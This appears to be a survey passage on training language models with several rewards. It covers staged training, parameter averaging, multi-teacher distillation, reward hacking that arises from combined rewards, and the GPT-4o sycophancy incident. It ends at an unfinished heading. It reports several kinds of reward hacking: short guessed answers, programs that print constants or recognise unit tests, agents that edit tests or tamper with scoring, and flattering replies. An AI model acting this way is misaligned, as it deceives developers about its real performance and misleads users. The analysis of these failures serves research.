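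*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives practical reasons for training in stages. Developers can tune the settings for each domain, and less hardware sits idle when all the responses in a stage take about as long to write and check. The paper's model starts from the same pretrained network as Nemotron 3 Nano, which belongs to the family that NVIDIA trains on all tasks together. It scored higher than Nano on IFBench (82.9 against 71.5) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (87.2 against 68.3), but slightly lower on BFCL, a test of tool calls (52.9 against 53.8). The two models also had different fine-tuning data, so the gains may not be due to the stages.

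The stages still interfered with one another. As the number of tasks grew, some benchmark scores fell during later stages, so NVIDIA added a distillation step to recover them. It also trained some tasks jointly when they had similar formats, needed similar resources to check, and interfered little with one another.

### Does later training erase safety?

When a developer trains a model for safety first and helpfulness second, the second stage may undo the first. Studies of chat models have repeatedly found that further training weakens refusals, even when the new data is harmless. Plaut (2026) expected the same of agents, but found in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* that the effects of safety training may last.

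Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's records. After safety training, the model asked the user to confirm the dose.

Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, on pairs of recorded attempts at the tasks. A language model judge scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. To check that the models had not just learned the quirks of a single judge, Plaut trained them on one judge's scores and evaluated them with a different judge. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing.

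The main measure is the share of the safety gain that survives a second stage of training on helpfulness:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \to H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ means training on safety alone, $H$ means training on helpfulness alone, and $S \to H$ means training on safety and then helpfulness. If the safety scores were 2.5 for $S$, 1.5 for $H$ and 2.34 for $S \to H$, persistence would be $(2.34 - 1.5)/(2.5 - 1.5)$, or 84%.

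The real average was also 84%, at both strengths of regularisation that Plaut tried, with individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. When the safety stage came second, helpfulness persistence averaged only 11% at one strength and 4% at the other, neither clearly different from zero. Both orders therefore produced safer, less helpful agents than training on helpfulness alone.

The helpfulness training may have been weak, an explanation Plaut doubts but could not rule out. If it had no effect at all, safety persistence would be 100% and helpfulness persistence 0%, which is not far from what the study found. The helpfulness stage did move the scores in the expected direction, but only slightly. The study also covers a single benchmark and uses DPO on small models, so it provides little evidence about how long safety would last through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

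Training on safety and helpfulness together didn't remove the trade-off between them either. Across all the training sequences, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. The result of joint training fell on the same line, even though the data included agents that scored well on both. That dataset was smaller than the others, which may have limited the result.

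### Averaging the parameters

Instead of training one model in stages, developers can train one copy per reward and average the copies' parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced this method for models trained on different rewards. If $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$, the merged model is

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

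If $\lambda$ is 0.5 for each of two copies, a parameter that is 0.20 in one and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25 in the merged model. The merged model is no larger or slower than either copy.

Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the copies starting from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together. They then test whether the merged model scores at least the average of the copies' scores on each reward. If one copy scores 0.8 for completeness and 0.4 for accuracy, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.9, the model halfway between them should score at least 0.65 on both.

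In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the merged models passed this test. For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, plotted the two scores, and compared the curve with one from models trained on weighted sums of the rewards. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. The weighted sums did better on news, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for averaging. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

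Averaging needs far fewer training runs when a developer wants to compare several balances. Comparing eleven balances between two rewards would take eleven runs with weighted sums but only two with averaging, plus some testing. Each run uses a single reward, so a reward with a larger scale can't dominate the other during training. A milder imbalance can still arise in the average, because a copy that moved further from the starting point has more effect on it.

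The experiments only partly test how the method handles conflicting rewards. When Rame and colleagues merged four versions of a conversational assistant, all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. The researchers did not test merging a model that helps plan bank robberies with one that refuses everything.

### Distillation from several teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. V3.2's specialists wrote answers for the final model to copy. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and the teacher rates them token by token, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes.

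*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used this method with several teachers:

1. Xiaomi fine-tunes a model on millions of examples to get the student.
2. It trains specialists separately with reinforcement learning, in areas such as search, coding, tool use, maths and safety. Each has rewards suited to its area, for example unit tests for coding and a rubric grader for safety.
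3. The student answers a prompt, and the software picks the teacher for that prompt's area.
4. The teacher calculates the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities becomes that token's advantage.

$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student is halfway through a maths solution that contains a slip, and only three words can come next (the probabilities are invented):

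| Next word | Student | Maths teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| "Wait" | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.10 |
| "Now" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Training makes "Wait" more likely at this point if the student writes it, and makes "So" less likely if the student writes that instead. The teacher's ratings can identify the step where the student should have stopped to check, whereas GRPO gives the whole solution a single advantage.

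By default, Xiaomi also adds $\alpha$ times the ordinary advantage from an outcome reward, such as one for a correct final answer. The teacher's ratings alone would not reward the student for outperforming the teacher. The extra term does, but it means developers must again choose a weight.

### What the student gained and lost

Xiaomi tested the student before and after distillation and compared it with the best teacher for each benchmark. These are eight of its twelve results:

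| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
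| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In the last three rows, the best teacher was the student itself, since Xiaomi had no specialist that did better.

A single student learned most of the specialists' skill in maths and programming, which is the strongest result here. But Xiaomi's own figures contradict its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. The student scored below the best teacher on four of the twelve benchmarks. In web search it closed less than a third of the gap to the best teacher, and in creative writing it scored lower than before distillation. Differences of a few tenths of a point, as on AIME, are weak evidence of a gain or a loss.

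Xiaomi used the same method for its next model, MiMo-V2.5, and extended it to images. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the teachers include a frozen copy of the student. On prompts where a specialist would push the student toward unfamiliar behavior, the frozen copy keeps the student close to its existing behavior. This could prevent losses like the one in creative writing.

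### DeepSeek replaces its merged stage

DeepSeek changed its recipe again in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), entirely replacing the merged reinforcement learning stage of V3.2 with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek now says that mixed reinforcement learning and parameter averaging often make a model worse at some tasks, and that distillation largely avoids this.

Separate training also let DeepSeek use conflicting rewards. V4 has three reasoning modes, from quick answers to very long reasoning, and DeepSeek trained specialists for them with different length penalties. A single weight on length could not have produced both the short and the long answers. In the final model, the response format distinguishes the modes, and the longest mode also has a special instruction.

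The distillation itself is more thorough than Xiaomi's. In the example above, the student receives −0.85 or +1.10 depending on which word it happens to write, so the signal is noisy. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{student}}(v) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

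For the three words in the table, this gives 0.37 whichever word the student writes. DeepSeek found that the full comparison made training more stable. To avoid storing so many probabilities, the software saves the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a smaller model with four teachers, uses a compromise that needs fewer resources. It keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens separate and groups the rest together.

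### Choosing the teacher

Distillation removes most of the mismatch between reward scales, because the student receives what each specialist learned from its rewards as probabilities. A very confident teacher can still influence the student more than a less confident one. For example, if the maths teacher gave "So" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.3, the advantage would be −6.55 instead of −0.85.

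Each specialist can still hack its own reward, and distillation then teaches the student the same hack. If a coding specialist has learned to write programs that recognise the unit tests and print the expected output, it gives such programs a high probability, so the student receives a positive advantage for writing them. Adding an outcome reward wouldn't help if it came from the same tests. On open-ended tasks, V4's specialists also grade their own answers against rubrics, which creates a risk that Kimi K2 shares.

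Someone also has to decide which teacher governs a prompt. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists this among the choices the method leaves open, along with how to weight each teacher and how to handle conflicts. For example, a request for a program that copies the passwords saved in a browser belongs to both coding and safety. The coding teacher might write the program 99% of the time, while the safety teacher might refuse 99% of the time.

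DeepSeek's objective can give weight to several teachers at once:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

With equal weights on these two teachers, the student that minimises this loss would write the program half the time and refuse half the time, which neither teacher would do. DeepSeek intends the student to learn from the expert relevant to the task, and Xiaomi and *Micius-Flash* assign one teacher to each prompt. That avoids the random split, but if the software classifies the request as coding, the student gets no training signal from the safety teacher on that request.

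## Reward hacking that comes from the combination

A policy can hack a combined reward even if every scorer measures what it should. If one scorer rewards correct answers and another rewards short ones, a short guess can get a higher total than a worked solution. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple mathematical model and reproduce it in training runs. OpenAI gave a related explanation for why an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

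### A guess that always earns something

The model has one prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward for brevity. The policy can give a short guess, which favours the auxiliary reward, or a worked solution, which favours the primary one. A third option earns nothing.

The task has two parameters. Compatibility is the chance that a response earns both rewards, which is the same for guesses and worked solutions. The primary success rate is the chance that a worked solution is correct when it does not earn both rewards. If compatibility is 0.1 and the primary success rate is 0.9, a worked solution is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the developer's true aim is 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the auxiliary reward.

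| Response | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward | Average of the two | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Worked solution | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.83 |

Averaging the two rewards scores the guess slightly higher than the worked solution, although the solution is worth more than four times as much to the developer. The guess always earns at least one reward, but 9% of worked solutions earn neither because they are both wrong and long.

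Correcting the developer's weights may not prevent this hacking. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected training reward would equal the true reward and clearly favour the solution, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the weights. If the developer cared equally about both goals, the guess would be the better response on average, so Li and colleagues speak of hacking only when the true reward favours the solution.

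### What the theorem covers

A combining rule is symmetric if swapping the two scores leaves the result unchanged, as with an average. The theorem covers symmetric rules that satisfy

$$f(0,0) < f(0,1) = f(1,0) \le f(1,1)$$

so one reward must pay more than none, and two must pay at least as much as one. If compatibility and the primary success rate are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the short guess towards 1. This happens from any starting policy that gives each option some probability, even one that strongly prefers the solution.

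The proof compares the guess with the solution case by case. The two are equally likely to earn both rewards at once. In every other case the guess earns one reward, while the solution only sometimes earns one of equal value. Since GRPO's advantage rises with a response's own reward, the guess has the higher average advantage.

The proof treats the policy as three probabilities for a single prompt, leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and replaces the noisy updates of real training with their average. It also describes only where training ends. In one calculation with the numbers above, the policy initially chose the solution 45% of the time, the guess 5% and the useless option 50%. Training first favoured the solution, because it was much better than the useless option, and the true reward rose. The guess took over later, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates. With other settings this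 took a million updates, so a real run may stop long before the guess takes over.

The proof does not extend to rules that normalise each reward separately, such as GDPO and MO-GRPO, and under these rules the rewards can cancel out. Suppose a group contains three short wrong answers and one long correct one. After normalisation, the correct answer gets +1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for brevity, while each wrong answer gets −0.58 for correctness and +0.58 for brevity. With equal weights, all four advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing about which kind of answer is better.

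Separate normalisation favours a rare correct answer in other groups, but often by too little to outweigh the more common guesses. In a group of eight with six short guesses, one long correct answer and one response that earns nothing, the correct answer gets +0.91 and each guess gets +0.20. The six guesses together get +1.20, so training still pushes harder towards guessing. In the mathematical model, MO-GRPO converges to guessing if compatibility is below about 0.18. Above that, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

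### Nine-token answers

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with responses limited to 512 tokens. The primary reward was for a correct final answer and the auxiliary reward for using fewer than 200 tokens. Some correct solutions are that short, so the two goals are partly compatible. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

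| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Average of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Each reward normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
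| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Five of the six combinations produced a policy that writes the word "Answer" and a guessed number. After training on the sum of the rewards, the smaller model replied "1" when asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21. The same model trained on correctness alone worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens.

The averaging rule gives this behaviour the highest reward. The guessing policy is right 20.7% of the time and always short, so it receives an average of 0.60 per response. The policy trained for correctness is right 50.3% of the time and short 19.9% of the time, so it receives 0.35. The policy trained with Trust-Anchored Gating solves far more problems than the guessing policy but would receive only 0.57 under this rule.

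The tight token limit probably made the collapse worse. The starting model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so the limit must have cut many of them off before they reached an answer. This made the correctness reward unusually hard to earn at first. With a 30-billion-parameter model, a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity threshold of 512, averaging reduced accuracy only from 70.8% to 57.9%, though the policy repeatedly alternated between very short answers and longer ones. Accuracy also fell much less in NVIDIA's GDPO experiments, where the length target was 4,000 tokens.

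A second maths test used an auxiliary reward for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on the averaged reward learned to give a negative answer every time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. One scorer was flawed by design here, so the brevity test is better evidence that two sound scorers can produce a bad result. But the negative-answer test shows that the damage can appear late. For most of the run, the 30-billion-parameter model trained on the averaged reward was as accurate as the one trained on correctness, but its accuracy then fell to 4.4%.

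The same thing happened with code when the auxiliary reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Averaging the rewards lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 from 0.459 before training to 0.350, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593. In one example, a smaller model trained on the average wrote a program that printed a constant without reading its input.

### Why smaller weights and penalties failed

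The 0.9/0.1 weighting worked in only one of four cases, which covered two maths tests at two model sizes. On the negative-answer test, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with the correctness reward alone, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell to 0.040. On the brevity test, the weighting failed at both sizes. When Li and colleagues varied the auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 for the smaller model on the negative-answer test, lower weights only delayed the collapse.

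GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards cancels the auxiliary weight in any group without a correct response, as it did with the length weight in NVIDIA's experiments. A weaker model has more such groups, which is probably why the same weights failed at the smaller size.

In the mathematical model with zero compatibility, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe at a primary success rate of 0.9. At a success rate of 0.3, an auxiliary weight of one thousandth of the primary weight can still lead to the guess if the policy already favors it. Without the division, the auxiliary weight only has to stay below 0.3 times the primary weight. Li and colleagues also saw collapse when they trained without the division, but they used equal weights and did not test whether a small auxiliary weight would be safe.

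The Lagrangian rule set a minimum for the auxiliary reward instead of a limit on harm. The total reward was correctness plus $\nu$ times the auxiliary reward, with $\nu$ starting at 0.5. The rule raised $\nu$ when fewer than half of the responses earned the auxiliary reward and lowered it when more than half did. Once nearly all responses earned it, $\nu$ fell by about 0.025 per step and reached zero within about 20 steps. The policy then trained on correctness alone but did not recover, probably because it was by then writing so few full solutions that GRPO had almost none to reinforce.

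This is not quite a fair test of the constrained method by Moskovitz and colleagues that inspired it, because their most successful version lets the multiplier turn negative, while Li and colleagues did not let theirs go below zero.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. The policies still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 and hardly learned anything with a coefficient of 1, where the larger model's accuracy on the brevity test rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

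### Taking the lower score, or multiplying

If the reward is the lower of the two scores, a short wrong answer earns nothing, so the theorem does not apply. Both Qwen models still collapsed on the brevity test, but for a different reason. Training never reached the better policy, even though this rule gives it a higher average reward. The larger model's guessing policy earned the reward on 20.5% of its responses, while the better policy, trained with Trust-Anchored Gating, would have earned it on 33.2%.

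The larger model's starting point may explain this. Only 0.3% of its first responses were both correct and short, and a correct solution of 310 tokens earned no more reward than a wrong one. A bare guess was right about a fifth of the time, so guessing was the easiest way to increase the reward. Llama models that already solved about half of their problems did better under the same rule. They kept their accuracy between 55% and 62% by reasoning within their 128-token brevity limit, though training on correctness alone gave 76.6%.

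For scores of 0 and 1, the lower score and the product are equal, so these results also apply to multiplication. They apply less directly to graded scores. Suppose the brevity score were 1 for responses of up to 200 tokens and 200 divided by the total length for longer ones. A 310-token response would score 0.65, and a policy that is right half the time at that length would get an average reward of about 0.32, more than the 0.21 from guessing. Better reasoning would then increase the reward even before the solutions got shorter. But the starting model, which is right 5% of the time at 497 tokens, would average only 0.02, so training could still favor guessing early on.

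OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies graded scores for helpfulness and safety, seems less exposed to this trap because most ordinary answers already comply with the safety policy, so the product is rarely close to zero at the start of training. The risk is greater on prompts where almost every useful answer scores near 0 for safety and a refusal reliably gets a small reward. Li and colleagues did not test graded products, so the size of that risk is unknown.

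Another drawback of taking the minimum of graded scores is that improving any score but the lowest doesn't raise the reward. If an answer scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.6 for clarity, raising clarity to 0.9 increases the product from 0.30 to 0.45 but leaves the minimum at 0.5. A scorer that tends to give low marks would also determine most of the rewards.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

The method that Li and colleagues propose pays auxiliary rewards only if the response earns the primary reward $R_P$:

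$$R = R_P\, \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

$R_k$ is an auxiliary reward and $\lambda_k$ sets its size. With one auxiliary reward and a $\lambda$ of 1, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The gate is not new, because when the primary reward is 0 or 1, this is the conditional reward from the section on multiplying scores, divided by a constant that GRPO's normalisation removes. A second theorem shows that with this reward the mathematical model ends up at the worked solution for any positive $\lambda$, if worked solutions sometimes succeed and compatibility is below 1.

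In the brevity test, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses were 44% shorter with the gate than with training on correctness alone, but its pass@4 was 5.3 points lower. The exact value of $\lambda$ mattered little. In the smaller model, values from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone and 11.9% for averaging.

Even with the gate, the policy also gives short answers that are wrong. These made up about 37% of the larger model's responses, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. The policy can't reliably predict which attempts will succeed, so it also writes briefly on problems that need more work. This may account for much of the lost accuracy.

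The gate's advantage was also smaller on Llama models. With the brevity reward, the gate gave accuracies of 65.7% and 62.7% for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, and several other rules reached 55% to 62%. Training on correctness alone gave 76.6% for both models. On the negative-answer test, however, the gate matched correctness-only training, while the other combinations collapsed.

### Choosing which reward comes first

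The newer part of the method is a test for choosing the primary reward, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. They train one copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, using the KL divergence per token. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the anchor. They then discard the copies and begin the combined training from the starting model.

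The software measures the divergence on text from the trained copy, on the assumption that a policy usually exploits a reward by adopting behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Suppose a type of response rises from one in a million to 5% of all responses. The divergence is about 0.49 when measured on the copy's text, and would be 0.84 if the response had started at one in a billion. It is about 0.05 in both cases when measured on the original model's text, because the original model hardly ever writes such a response.

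Correctness became the anchor in every test. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the copy trained on correctness had a divergence of 1.01 per token, and the copy trained on brevity had 4.18. When measured on the original model's text, the divergences were 0.68 and 0.15, which would have made brevity the anchor.

But in all of these experiments, the researchers already knew that correctness was the main goal, as most developers would. The test measures how unusual the rewarded behaviour is, not how much it matters. A reward for writing grammatical sentences would barely change a model that already writes them, so it could become the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward agrees with the true goal.

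The method also needs one goal that outranks the others, but neither safety nor helpfulness always outranks the other. In the bank robbery example from the first section, with scores reduced to 0 or 1 and a $\lambda$ of 1, anchoring on safety would give the bare refusal half the full reward, and anchoring on helpfulness would give half to the workable plan. The experiments used only synthetic auxiliary rewards, scored 0 or 1, and models of up to 30 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how often commercial training runs with many graded scorers fail in this way.

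### The GPT-4o update

The best-known commercial case is less extreme and much less well documented. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained of constant flattery. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

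OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights or the formula, but a weighted sum shows how this could happen without any change to the primary reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, mention a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. Here are two possible replies, with invented scores:

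| Reply | Primary reward | User-feedback reward | Total with feedback weight 0.5 | Total with feedback weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Flattering | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The primary reward prefers the frank reply by 0.6 points in both cases. Once the feedback weight passes 0.75, that is no longer enough.

This case differs from the brevity test because the feedback reward was itself biased towards agreeable answers. The combination mattered because another reward had been compensating for that bias. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It published no comparison of models trained with and without the feedback reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the feedback reward.

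The reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries for *The New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But they also report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. If the feedback reward was new in April, it can't have caused the sycophancy in the March version.

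It is also unclear how new the reward was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the first time after collecting them for years. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so it may have used them before in some other form.

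### What the tests missed

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to it daily. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattery would do well in them.

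None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. In its first statement, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback. OpenAI did not explain in either statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how much weight it would give it.

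### A user-feedback reward with published weights

Meta has published the kind of measurements that OpenAI did not. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and varied the weight on hearts:

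| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The second column comes from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. Because hearts are so rare, the 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The paper claims that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop in helpfulness. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts at both weights.

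Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and in some conversations the version with the highest weight did so after every message. One of the heart-trained models answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

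Before this training, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation shows that the score can predict how users will react to such models, but not that it stays accurate once a policy trains against it.

The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely reward them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to correct the bias, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary reward to limit sycophancy. But each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the premature goodbyes that the policy generated on prompts from the heart set.

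Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye could then earn that reward at the end of a conversation but not at the beginning. Comparing each response with a baseline answer, as Meta's CGPO does, would probably work better than a fixed threshold, because a reward model's scale can vary between prompts.

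## Reward hacking of single scorers and the value of extra layers

In the brevity experiments, both scorers worked as intended, but the way they were combined caused the damage. Reward hacking can also start with one faulty scorer, as when Meta's heart reward favoured early goodbyes. Developers often add another scorer to catch such errors, but this works only if the new scorer gives low scores to the responses that the old one overrates.

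### A score that rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study measuring reward hacking. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers at OpenAI replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

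The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score followed one formula when the researchers sampled $n$ responses and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$), and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the small model's errors cancel it. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, picking the best of 6 responses gives a gold score of 0.74, picking the best of 150 gives 1.00, and picking the best of 22,000 gives only 0.75. With so many responses to choose from, the selected response is often one that the small model scores far too high.

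Larger reward models allowed higher gold scores. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They did not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that a policy with a divergence of at most $K$, guided by $M$ comparisons, can gain no more than

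$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In the simplest case, with $p = 1$, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.2 standard deviations and 300,000 allow up to 5.2. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 24%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, which is 13.3 for 300,000 comparisons, moving further from the starting model can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors.

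In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ and a related method of reweighting responses. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain, so developers can't use 13.3 directly as a limit for PPO or GRPO.

### What reward models overrate

Gao's curve shows when a policy starts to exploit a reward model, but not how. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for specific patterns in the answers of policies trained at Google. They trained their helpfulness reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, in which people had shown no preference for lists: about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in a list format. By the end of the policy's training, about half of its answers used one.

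Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length during training, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both. A reward for factual accuracy instead made news summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, since a summary can't misstate a detail such as the number of casualties if it leaves it out.

Training can exaggerate a liking for a certain tone in the same way, as it probably did with GPT-4o's flattery.

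### Tests that accept wrong programs

A verifier does not reward lists or flattery, but it checks only what its tests cover. If the only test of an addition program is 2 + 3, a program that always prints 5 passes. An agent with access to the files can also rewrite the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for further shortcuts, such as skipping a required check, inferring the answer from information stored near the task, and tampering with the function that computes the score. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such solutions.

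*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming tasks: hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edited test files. The tasks made it easy to hardcode answers or edit the tests. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and hidden tests added very little. Failing a hidden test also doesn't prove cheating, because an ordinary bug can cause the same failure.

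### Judges that accept an empty answer

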